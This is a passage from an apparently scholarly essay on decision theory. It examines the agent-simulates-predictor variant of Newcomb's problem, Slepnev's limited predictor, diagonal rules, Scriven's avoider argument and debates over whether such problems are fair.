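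If N is near 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, writing it in binary takes about 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ − 1 strings shorter than 40 bits, so an agent that checked one string per step would use roughly all its allowed steps before it reached any string long enough to contain N. The proof must also contain the rest of the world program and the reasoning. If these add only 1,000 bits, the search takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁴⁰ steps, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many as the predictor allows. A larger N doesn't help, because doubling N doubles the agent's time but also adds one bit to the proof, which doubles the search.

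Most numbers are like this. Fewer than 2³⁰ programs are shorter than 30 bits, so such programs can define fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below 2⁴⁰.

The agent with the oracle avoids this obstacle because it only has to write N into its questions, not search for a proof that contains N. A mathematician proving something about this world program would copy N from the source code, whereas exhaustive search in effect guesses the digits one by one. An agent that could also copy N would not need the search time that guessing those digits takes. So Slepnev's argument counts against exhaustive search, but leaves open whether an ordinary program with a better way of finding proofs could solve the problem for random N.

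### When N is huge but has a short definition

One reader offered 3^^^3 as a counterexample. In this notation 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing that many threes. Five characters define this enormous number, so it is far from random. Slepnev's obstacle doesn't apply to it because the length of the proof depends on the length of N's definition, while the time available depends on N itself.

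For numbers like this one, he had a three-stage agent that needs no oracle. It adapts an earlier design of his by adding a condition about the agent's own running time.

1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it searches all proofs up to length L for theorems of the form "if A = a and A runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then U = u". It stops at the first L for which it has at least one theorem about each action.
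2. It searches all proofs up to a greater length, f(L), for a theorem of the form "if A runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then A ≠ a". If it finds one, it does a.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest payoff found in the first stage.

Here f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L, and g(L) is an upper bound on the agent's total running time if its first search stops at L. The programmer can calculate g from the agent's design, because the agent does little besides run two searches of known size.

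The function f protects the agent from spurious proofs. Suppose the first stage found a proof that one-boxing within g(L) steps yields nothing. That proof has to quote the world program, so it can't be very short, and the intended proof, which shows that one-boxing in time yields $1,000,000, is unlikely to be exponentially longer. A search up to length 10^L would then cover a proof, made by combining these two, that A ≠ 1 if the agent finishes within g(L) steps. The agent would find this combined proof in its second stage and one-box within g(L) steps, making the proof's conclusion false. If the proof system is sound, the first stage therefore can't find the spurious proof. The protection fails if some spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one.

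In a discussion of the earlier design, a reader suggested the slower-growing f(L) = L + 1, and one of the replies accepted that this should work in practice. Another reply objected that a rival theorem, with a different payoff for the same action, could then have a proof only slightly longer than the first one, which would leave little reason to regard the shorter proof as the natural one. With f(L) = 10^L, the second stage ensures that any rival proof is far longer than the one the agent acts on. In the limited predictor problem, however, a longer second search means a larger g, so the agent needs a larger N.

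The function g lets the agent reason about the predictor without working out how long it will run. To prove that one-boxing pays, the agent assumes that it one-boxes and that it runs for fewer than g(L) steps. It then compares g(L) with the N in the predictor's code. If N is larger, the predictor's run of the agent will finish and return "one-box", so the predictor will fill the box. Using the same assumption about time, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. It then one-boxes and stops. Both of the assumptions it made about one-boxing are true, because g(L) is an upper bound on its running time.

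The agent succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is now the length of the intended proof. If proofs use an alphabet of ten symbols, the second search covers about 10^(10^L) strings, so g is doubly exponential. For an intended proof of 5,000 symbols, g(L) is roughly 10^(10^5,000). A much larger number can still be written in only ten characters, as 10^10^10^4, which equals 10^(10^10,000).

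A single exponential is not enough. If the predictor's code defines N as 10^k, where k is written in decimal and has no shorter definition, the proof needs about log₁₀ k digits just to write k. It also needs other symbols, so 10^L is greater than k, and g(L) is greater than 10^k, which is N. Slepnev wrote that the agent solves the problem when the predictor's code defines N by triple exponentials or an even more compact notation.

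No physical computer could carry out searches this large, and no physical predictor could wait for them. The result shows that an ordinary program can, in principle, work out before a fixed deadline that it should one-box, even though it relies on a proof about its own behaviour.

### Choosing how long to run

UDT was designed for what Slepnev calls decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on the action the agent returns. The agent makes the premise of the relevant theorem true by taking the best action. Slepnev argued more broadly that a program can treat other facts about itself the same way. It can work out how the payoff depends on both its action and its running time, then choose the best action and how long to run. He thought the idea would extend to memory use. He suggested that, with enough ingenuity, one could write a program that sometimes decides to waste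 time, or to run for an even number of clock cycles, because its world rewards this.

In the limited predictor problem, all the agent needs to know about its running time is an upper bound, such as g(L). Write u(a, t) for the payoff to an agent that returns action a after t steps. For two-boxing, u is always $1,000. For one-boxing, it is $1,000,000 if t is at most N and $0 otherwise. Neither payoff rises as t increases, so returning the same action earlier never hurts and the agent has no reason to consider waiting. The bound would be useless if the predictor filled the box only for agents that stop after an even number of steps. The ordinary Newcomb problem is a simple member of the same class, since its payoffs don't depend on t, and Slepnev's agent solves it too.

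One reader doubted whether the agent needed to mention its running time explicitly, because any proof of the simpler theorem "if A = a, then U = u" would have to account for the predictor's deadline anyway. Slepnev replied that the question was whether the agent would find such a proof, but he said the matter was a little tricky and the reader might be right.

Without the condition, a proof that one-boxing pays has to establish that the agent will finish in time, which depends on when the agent finds the proof. The reader tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that only a small step separates the theorem with the condition from the theorem without it. When Slepnev asked for a short proof of the theorem without the condition, the reader conceded that there was no obvious one, because an agent may easily prove a statement without being able to prove easily that it will do so. This explains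 why the condition is useful but doesn't show that the agent would fail without it, and neither of them claimed to have shown that.

### How the problem differs from ASP

In the limited predictor problem, the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and how long the agent takes to give it. In ASP, it also depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent. If the earlier program that counts up to a hundred-digit number returns "one-box" at the end, the ASP predictor can prove this and fill the box, but a limited predictor with any realistic N gives up and leaves the box empty. A second program might run for exactly as long and also return "one-box", but spend the time on a complicated search. The limited predictor treats the two programs alike, whereas the ASP predictor may find a short proof about the first and none about the second.

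LaVictoire notes in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* that extra computing power seems to hurt the agent in ASP. But in the limited predictor problem, extra power does no harm if the agent stops in time, and a halting oracle allows the agent to win for every sufficiently large N, whether or not N is random.

An agent can still lose the million in the limited predictor problem by trying to simulate the predictor. When the predictor runs the agent, the agent is still simulating the predictor after N steps, so the predictor stops and leaves the box empty. The real agent eventually learns this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, just as in ASP. But the limited predictor has not foreseen this reasoning. It leaves the box empty for any agent that is still running after N steps, so it would be wrong about an agent that was about to one-box.

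## Can an agent and its predictor both foresee each other?

Unlike the limited predictor, which can be wrong about an agent that is still thinking, Drescher's predictor has to be right about an agent that works out the prediction before it acts. An agent that knows the prediction could do the opposite, which makes such a predictor seem impossible at first. The original Newcomb's problem raised similar doubts. In 13 of the first 148 letters that readers sent to Scientific American to try to resolve the paradox, they called its conditions impossible or inconsistent. In another four, they argued that the predictor's existence leads to a logical contradiction.

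### Four ways to respond

Write P for the prediction and A for the action, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The agent computes P and then acts, so its action is a function of the prediction, A = f(P). The prediction is accurate if P = A, which means that an accurate prediction has to satisfy

P = f(P).

Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of f. With two possible predictions and two possible actions, there are only four functions.

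| Agent's response | If it computes "one-box" | If it computes "two-box" | Accurate predictions | Payoff if the prediction is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Copy the prediction | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Reverse the prediction | Two-boxes | One-boxes | None | None possible |

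If an agent always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, the prediction is always wrong. The agent gets $1,001,000 if the prediction is one-boxing and nothing if it is two-boxing.

The agent in ASP two-boxes for both values of P, so "two-box" is the only accurate prediction. The agent and predictor can therefore foresee each other without contradiction, as they do in LaVictoire's version.

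The agent and the predictor could foresee each other just as consistently if the agent computed the prediction and one-boxed regardless, and the agent would be $999,000 richer. Consistency therefore can't explain why the agent two-boxes. It two-boxes because its decision rule treats P as settled and picks the better action for each value of P.

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the condition for an accurate prediction in the same way, and call an agent that copies its prediction a fatalist. They regard the fatalist as an exception and expect equations of this form to have no solution in general. But most of the possible functions from predictions to actions do have a fixed point. If there are n actions, the agent can falsify each of the n predictions in n − 1 ways, so (n − 1)ⁿ of the nⁿ functions have no fixed point. That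 is a quarter of them for two actions, about 35% for ten, and always less than 37%. Some functions may be more common than others, though, and an agent that dislikes being predicted will choose one without a fixed point if it can.

### Scriven's argument

Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that an agent is unpredictable in principle if he wants above all to falsify any prediction of his choice, knows what information the predictor has, and has the time and equipment to work out what follows from it before he must choose. Suppose the information correctly implies that he will choose a certain option. A rational predictor then predicts this option. The agent repeats the calculation, learns the prediction and chooses something else, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information either contains a falsehood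 or implies nothing about which option the agent will choose.

The argument is meant to show more than that people can be hard to predict. If an agent tosses a coin between two options, the predictor still has an even chance of guessing right, but Scriven's agent leaves it with no rational grounds for any prediction, even if physics is deterministic. Scriven thought it would be easy to program a computer with the same motive.

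A bystander who knew what the predictor was going to predict could foresee the agent's choice, unless the agent wanted to defy the bystander as well. Scriven notes that the agent can defy only so many people at once. If the agent has two options and two people make opposite predictions, one of them will be right.

The proof works because this agent reverses the prediction, so P = f(P) has no solution. It doesn't apply to the other three functions. Scriven grants that a compulsive or a rationally benevolent person may be predictable even when they know the prediction, because such people don't share the wish to defy it. The agent in ASP doesn't share that wish either, because it only wants money. To reverse a prediction of two-boxing, it would have to take only the empty box and leave the $1,000, which it would do only if it valued surprising the predictor at more than $1,000.

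### Can both of them finish?

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), where they call his agent the avoider. They agree with Scriven that the predictor can't succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it, since the avoider duplicates and defies whatever prediction the predictor finally settles on. But they object that how much computing power each needs to finish in time depends on how much the other has. Scriven's argument is only interesting if the predictor has enough to finish its prediction, and it only works if the avoider has enough to finish duplicating that prediction.

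Let p be the amount of calculation available to the predictor and a the amount available to the avoider. Scriven's argument requires that both can finish their calculations for some p and a. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. Suppose, for example, that each party can foresee the other only by running the other's whole calculation plus one step of its own. Then the predictor needs p ≥ a + 1 and the avoider needs a ≥ p + 1, and no two numbers satisfy both. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider doesn't learn the prediction in time and the predictor is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

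They think an ambiguity hides the premise. For any given avoider, some predictor could calculate enough to predict him, and for any given predictor, some avoider could calculate enough to defy its prediction. Both claims can be true even if no predictor and avoider can each finish their calculations against the other.

Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by giving the avoider unlimited time to wait until he either duplicates the prediction or discovers that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either ever finished, the other eventually could, and the premise would be true. The premise is therefore false only if both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

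An agent and its predictor can't both foresee each other if the agent does the opposite of whatever is predicted. A sound predictor will never prove what such an agent will do if the agent has time to trace the proof search and respond to its result. A longer search helps the predictor only if the agent no longer has time to do this.

In ASP, however, both parties finish, because the predictor relies on a short proof about the agent instead of repeating its calculation. So a lack of time doesn't always prevent mutual prediction. The avoider prevents it by making his choice depend on the prediction in such a way that no prediction can be correct.

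Later versions of the argument don't depend on how long the prediction takes, because the predictor reveals its prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and flashes the other. The box needs almost no computing power, but a predictor with any amount of it can still fail, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. Rummens and Cuypers make a similar point by fixing a time for the prediction and a later time for the action. Extra speed doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its result while the agent can still react.

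Rummens and Cuypers also find a mistake in Scriven's conclusion. Suppose a predictor predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty whenever it can't find an accurate prediction. An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted will then one-box. The relevant facts do imply this choice, so anyone who has them can infer it, including the predictor. But if the predictor acted on this inference by filling the box, the agent would two-box. An observer outside the agent's world could predict the choice without this difficulty, because the observer's prediction would not affect anything in that world.

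So Scriven was right that no predictor can give an accurate prediction to an agent that will do the opposite of what is predicted, but wrong to conclude that the facts don't determine the agent's choice.

### The diagonal rule

Reversing predictions is also a standard method of proof in the theory of computation, called diagonalisation. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, begins with the best-known case, the halting problem. Suppose a universal predictor could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. One could then write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and does the opposite, stopping if predicted to run forever and running forever if predicted to stop. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no universal predictor exists. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that this proof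 has the same structure as the argument about the red and green lights.

The diagonal rule applies the method to an agent's own reasoning. The agent takes any action that its proof system S proves it will not take. The oracle agent in the previous section follows this rule as its first step, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule prevents the agent from learning its decision too early. If S proved A ≠ 2 before the agent had decided, S could also prove any payoff for two-boxing, such as a loss of $300 or a gain of ten billion dollars, and the agent would act on whichever proof it found first. With the rule, the agent would respond to a proof of A ≠ 2 by two-boxing, so a sound S never proves A ≠ 1 or A ≠ 2. The agent can then suppose that it takes either action without deriving a contradiction in S.

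Unlike an agent that reverses the predictor's predictions, an agent with this rule loses nothing by defying the predictor, because it never has to carry out its threat.

An agent without an oracle can't check every proof, but Nesov found a finite version. In Newcomb's problem, each action's correct payoff has a proof that doesn't depend on the agent's code. Let L be the length of the longer proof. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will find both by L, so it only has to avoid predicting itself until then. As with Slepnev's three-stage agent, a spurious proof about one-boxing would combine with the correct one into a proof that A ≠ 1. If the spurious proof is no longer than L, the combined proof is at most slightly longer than 2L, so the agent can apply the diagonal rule to proofs up to that length and then compare payoffs.

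If L is 5,000 symbols, Nesov's agent has to search proofs of slightly more than 10,000 symbols. Slepnev's three-stage agent would search proofs of up to 10^5,000 symbols but, unlike Nesov's, doesn't need to know L in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might make the proofs longer and raise L as well. Nesov agreed that this could happen in other problems, though not in this one.

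The rule makes the agent unpredictable to S, and so to a predictor that can prove only what S proves. A predictor that can also use the fact that S is sound can prove that the agent will never use the rule, and then work out which payoffs the agent will find. Slepnev's proof that the oracle agent one-boxes relies on the soundness of S in this way, and he confirmed to a reader that S can't prove the lemma about payoffs that the proof needs. A predictor that runs the agent, as in the limited predictor problem, doesn't need a proof.

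Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar rule for agents that learn from experience, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This gives the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise never try, but the evidence can mislead it if others can predict its habits. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the guard, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the interviewer would foresee a settled policy of stealing and reject the applicant.

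Nesov also tried to use the diagonal rule to solve ASP. In his version, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent spends a small number of steps, M, looking for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, and two-boxes if it finds one. If both proof systems are sound, the agent won't find one, since it would then two-box even though the predictor had proved that it one-boxes. But the agent might still prove that *if* it one-boxes, the predictor will have predicted this, which would give it a reason to one-box. Nesov suggested that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given an assumption about one's own action. Programs that cooperate with each other rely on similar conditional proofs.

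Dai objected that if the predictor does predict one-boxing, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor. Nesov replied that M is too small for a simulation, and that the agent would decide before it had time for one. The design depends on the agent not simulating the predictor before it decides. If the agent learned of a prediction of one-boxing, it would two-box, so f(1) = 2 and a prediction of one-boxing could never be accurate, whatever the value of f(2). Nesov hadn't proved that the two programs would settle on one-boxing, and listed this as an open problem. He also had no complete answer when Dai asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable.

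### When the prediction is revealed

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there, so it knows the prediction without computing anything. The four functions are the same as before, but the predictor can now choose the action of an agent that copies the prediction. If the predictor fills the box, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. Both predictions are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

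Demski and Garrabrant point out that any predictor that can decide what to tell an agent can steer it by choosing among the consistent predictions, meaning those the agent would fulfil after hearing them. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a man reads a complete and accurate book about his own life, including his future. They allow that such a book could exist, but only if his reactions to reading it happen to make every prediction in it true. If more than one book would meet this condition, the book's author could decide which life the man leads.

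Pollsters face the same problem with a whole electorate. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who knows how voters react to forecasts can sometimes publish one that stays accurate after they react. Scriven objected that there may be no such forecast if voters react abruptly when the forecast passes 50%. Suppose a candidate will get 55% of the vote if the forecast gives her 50% or less, but if it gives her more, a tenth of the electorate will switch to the underdog and she will get 45%. Then any forecast above 50% will be too high, and any other forecast will be too low.

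The agent can prevent the predictor from steering it because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent chooses how it responds to each prediction. If it does the opposite of whatever is predicted, the predictor must either be wrong or withhold its prediction. If it always one-boxes, an accurate predictor has to fill the box.

Copying the prediction and always one-boxing differ only in what the agent does when it sees an empty box. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty with probability q for an agent that copies, and by mistake with probability e for an agent that always one-boxes. The copying agent gets 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000q dollars on average, and the other gets 1,000,000(1 − e). Always one-boxing is therefore better when e < 0.999q. If the predictor would toss a coin to choose between the two accurate predictions, q is 0.5, and always one-boxing is better when e is below 49.95%.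 An agent that always one-boxes must leave the $1,000 behind even when it sees that the predictor has mistakenly left the box empty.

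## Is it a mistake to two-box, and is the problem fair?

Suppose an agent finds that the opaque box is empty and takes only that box. It gets nothing when it could have had $1,000, which looks like a plain mistake. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* generalizes this into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows the state of the world and the payoff of each action should choose the action with the highest payoff. Such an agent has no probabilities to weigh, so disputes about expected utility shouldn't matter. The agent in ASP seems to be in this position once it has simulated the predictor. It knows the contents of the box as surely as if it could see them, and taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more.

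Evidential decision theorists can accept this too. EDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary problem because the choice is evidence about the box's contents, but an agent that already knows the contents gets no further evidence from its choice. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent. They end up poor in ASP for the same reason, so the case for two-boxing there depends on holding fixed whatever the agent has learned, not on CDT.

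Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and would also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. Under functional decision theory, the agent should therefore refuse, even after receiving the threat and knowing that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, which means losing $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

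The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls such advice insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. He argues that it doesn't help this person that people who refuse to pay are seldom threatened, because the threat has already been made. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

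### Does being richer show that one-boxers are right?

One-boxers traditionally ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene tries to work out what this question shows by comparing decision theorists with scientists who test medicines. An experiment varies one thing and holds other causes fixed, and in Newcomb's problem we can choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the box fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. If we vary the decision theory and let an accurate predictor respond to each, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1,000,000, and the others tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's account one-boxers can keep causal reasoning if they apply it to theories instead of acts.

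Greene also wants these experiments to control for differences in cognitive ability. In ASP, a very powerful agent gets $1,000 and a one-line program gets $1,000,000, but they differ in ability as well as in how they decide. A better comparison is with an equally powerful agent that computes the prediction and one-boxes regardless. If the predictor can tell that this agent's program ends by one-boxing, the agent still gets $999,000 more than the one that two-boxes.

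Schwarz objects that it isn't obvious who does better. Among people who see a full box, two-boxers leave with more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who see an empty one. One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them see a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer trying to build a successful agent would take this into account, but he thinks the engineer's choice would depend on the environment. For example, someone might offer good options to causal decision theorists and bad ones to followers of functional decision theory.

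He also gives a case where following functional decision theory makes someone's life worse, even though nobody punishes people for following it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing very highly. So the theory tells him to have children, while CDT would let him avoid the misery.

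Yudkowsky and Soares give another argument against treating predictions as fixed. In their example, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has predicted perfectly whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. Suppose she follows CDT and assigns probability q to Death being in Damascus. Treating his location as independent of her choice, she calculates a chance of survival of q if she flees and 1 − q if she stays. The larger of these is at least a half, so she declines to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give her a real 50% chance of escaping, although she knows that she will certainly die without it.

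This is a serious objection to an agent that doesn't know the prediction and reasons as if the prediction might be wrong. It is weaker against the agent in ASP, which knows the prediction and has no false beliefs about its chances. The woman also couldn't have the ASP agent's abilities without changing the story. If she could compute Death's appointment, she would go to the other city, so no appointment would be accurate.

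The engineer and the agent facing an empty box can therefore both be right, because they are answering different questions. An engineer building an agent for ASP should make it one-box in a way that the predictor can recognise. Once the box is empty, one-boxing costs the agent $1,000. The dispute is over whether a rational agent should still act as its engineer would have wanted. Two-boxers say that the engineer's reason no longer applies because the predictor has finished. Their opponents say that the box is empty only because the predictor correctly foresaw that the agent would two-box at this point.

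### What makes a problem fair?

Two-boxers can also say that the problem rewards irrationality, and that losing a rigged game doesn't count against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such games exist. In their example, a predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows the silly rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and punish everyone else.

They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. The ordinary Newcomb problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor rewards anyone who will one-box, whatever the reason, and any agent is free to one-box.

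Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't made the definition precise. Suppose someone has a copy of one particular agent and punishes every agent that acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the action, but the copied agent can never avoid it, while others can. It would be fairer to test each agent against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make this kind of adjustment in general.

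They also say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't care how or why people one-box, "so long as you one-box predictably". The word "predictably" matters a great deal in ASP. Suppose the predictor never proves anything false and fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The payoffs are then:

| | Predictor can prove what the agent will do | Predictor can't prove it |
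|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two programs that both one-box can receive different amounts because one is easier to reason about, so ASP doesn't meet the definition of fairness. But the amounts in the bottom row are equal, so the agent that loses in ASP by taking both boxes gets what every other two-boxer gets. Unfairness therefore doesn't explain its loss. ASP would be unfair to an agent that was going to one-box, but for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow.

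### May a predictor look at more than the strategy?

When Slepnev published the problem in 2011, one commenter argued that it was badly formed. He distinguished a strategy, which specifies what to do in each situation, from a decision theory, which takes a description of the world and produces a strategy. In his scheme, the world is a function that takes a strategy and returns an outcome. The predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Without this restriction, he said, one could invent a problem that only followers of a ridiculous theory could win. As a test, he proposed that a well-formed problem must stay the same if the agent can rewrite itself after reading the problem and before the world program starts.

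The restriction makes ASP easy. The agent hands the predictor one of two strategies, "one-box" or "two-box". The predictor reads it and fills the box accordingly, so the agent hands over "one-box". But Drescher's agent is still reasoning when the predictor makes its forecast and has not handed over anything. The scheme removes the difficulty by assuming that the agent has already settled on a strategy and that the predictor can see it.

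Nesov replied that the real world doesn't keep strategies and decision theories separate. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename every symbol, run the copy inside several layers of emulators, and put the result into the world program. The world would then depend on the agent's choice in a way that its official input didn't show. The commenter answered that his scheme doesn't allow this, because the world program is written before the agent's strategy is determined. Nesov pointed out that one can copy an agent's code without knowing what strategy it will produce. An agent has to discover how the world depends on it, and a theory that takes this dependence as given leaves part of the problem unsolved.

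Slepnev conceded that the predictor looks inside the agent, but he still thought the problem fair "in a certain sense" because the prediction depends logically on the decision. A stupid agent gets the million if it always one-boxes but not if it always two-boxes. The commenter objected that Slepnev's approach would also allow a problem in which the agent gets a dollar if and only if its source code, read as a number, is prime. Nesov saw no harm in that, since a decision theory can correctly imply that the agent's choice makes no difference. The prime-number example also differs from ASP, where an agent can change its payoff by changing what it does, provided the predictor can recognise the change.

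Chris Leong raised the issue again on LessWrong in 2019. He agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision. But he wrote that the algorithm matters in ASP, because the predictor can predict only agents below a certain level of complexity. This leaves open whether their defence also works for ASP.

By then Slepnev had become more doubtful, and said that ASP didn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he described as basically equivalent: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic, the logic of statements about what can be proved. None of them covered ordinary programs without oracles, and he couldn't translate ASP into any of them. He left open whether someone might find a better definition.

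Dai rejected the demand for fairness. He considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and ASP captures an aspect of bargaining, where a player can gain by ignoring what a cleverer opponent will do. He also saw no reason to think the problem unsolvable. When Leong suggested that doing well on ASP would mean doing badly elsewhere, Dai proposed combining a theory that does well on problems like ASP with one that does well on everything else, using a third theory to identify the kind of problem and choose between them.

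Dai's combination would work if the agent only had to give the right answer. In ASP, the predictor must also be able to prove that the combined theory will recognise the problem and choose the part that one-boxes, and the recognition step could be too complicated for the predictor to follow. Dai's argument therefore gives a reason to look for a general theory that wins in ASP, but doesn't show that one exists.

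Jessica Taylor gave the most favourable answer. She imagined a long sequence of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor know the outcomes of all earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. If the agent consistently follows some policy, the predictor eventually learns it from the agent's record, so even an agent with unreadable code can earn the million by one-boxing often enough. This version comes close to meeting the definition of fairness, but it replaces a predictor that has to understand the agent with one that can learn from examples.

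The predictor must also respond to something about the agent. In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, half-jokingly described a predictor consisting of the single instruction "return DEFECT", with a code comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will. If a predictor can be arbitrarily weak, this one seems to count as a predictor, and an agent has no reason to cooperate with it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agreed that at some point a predictor is too weak for the agent to care about. LaVictoire's predictor isn't that weak, because it would fill the box for a different program.

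### Could the agent be a simulated copy?

Another argument for one-boxing keeps CDT and gives up only the agent's certainty that it is the original and not a copy. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. You could base your choice on any memory, for instance by counting the letters in a few words from your childhood and one-boxing if the total is odd. A reliable predictor would have to foresee this, so Aaronson concludes that it must be running a copy of you. You can't tell which one you are, and if you are the copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

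Let s be the probability that the agent gives to being the copy, and suppose that it cares only about how much the original wins. If it is the copy, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the original's winnings. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), that is, when s > 1/1,001.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start with an agent that thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so one-boxing is worth $499,500 more to it. They also consider a predictor that tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads, which makes it right only 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities when the number of copies depends on a coin, but the two standard answers make s either 1/4 or 1/3, both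 far above the threshold.

In ASP, the predictor relies on a short proof instead of running a copy of the agent, and checking the proof doesn't involve carrying out the agent's deliberation. A commenter on Aaronson's post anticipated this kind of shortcut, writing that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to find out whether a person knew it and accepted it. Aaronson's example of the letters shows that some people would be hard to predict without a full simulation, but a predictor that meets only agents with simple reasons for their choices can predict them with much less.

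Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates it. If something will act exactly as an agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself. But the agent in ASP has already computed the prediction. Once it knows that the predictor expects two-boxing, it can't also believe the prediction will match whatever it now chooses.

Their mathematical results don't cover this predictor either. They assume that the agent can randomise and that the prediction changes continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing. A predictor that fills the box only after proving that the agent will one-box leaves it empty if the agent one-boxes with probability 0.999, but may fill it if the probability is exactly 1. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a copy make CDT always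 compatible with the policy that is best in advance.

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that whether one-boxing is right depends on whether the participant could be a copy. He argues that people should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns in human behaviour, even though such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. He thinks nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating their thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the simulation, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

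Neal ties the predictor's reliability to simulation, but the predictor in ASP is reliable without running one. This is possible because the agent is a program with a known design, not a human being. By Neal's reasoning, the agent should then two-box. ASP also violates one of his conditions for a Newcomb problem, that nothing the participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. An agent that has computed that the predictor predicts two-boxing knows that the prediction is correct if it two-boxes and wrong if it one-boxes.

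The argument works better in Slepnev's limited predictor problem, where the predictor actually runs a copy of the agent for N steps. During those steps the agent may be the copy, so it has a good reason to one-box. The predictor then stops the copy, so an agent still running at step N + 1 must be the original. Its probability of being the copy, s, is now zero, and under CDT it should take both boxes. Simulating the predictor takes more than N steps, so an agent that knows the prediction also knows that it isn't the copy.

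### Should an impatient agent two-box?

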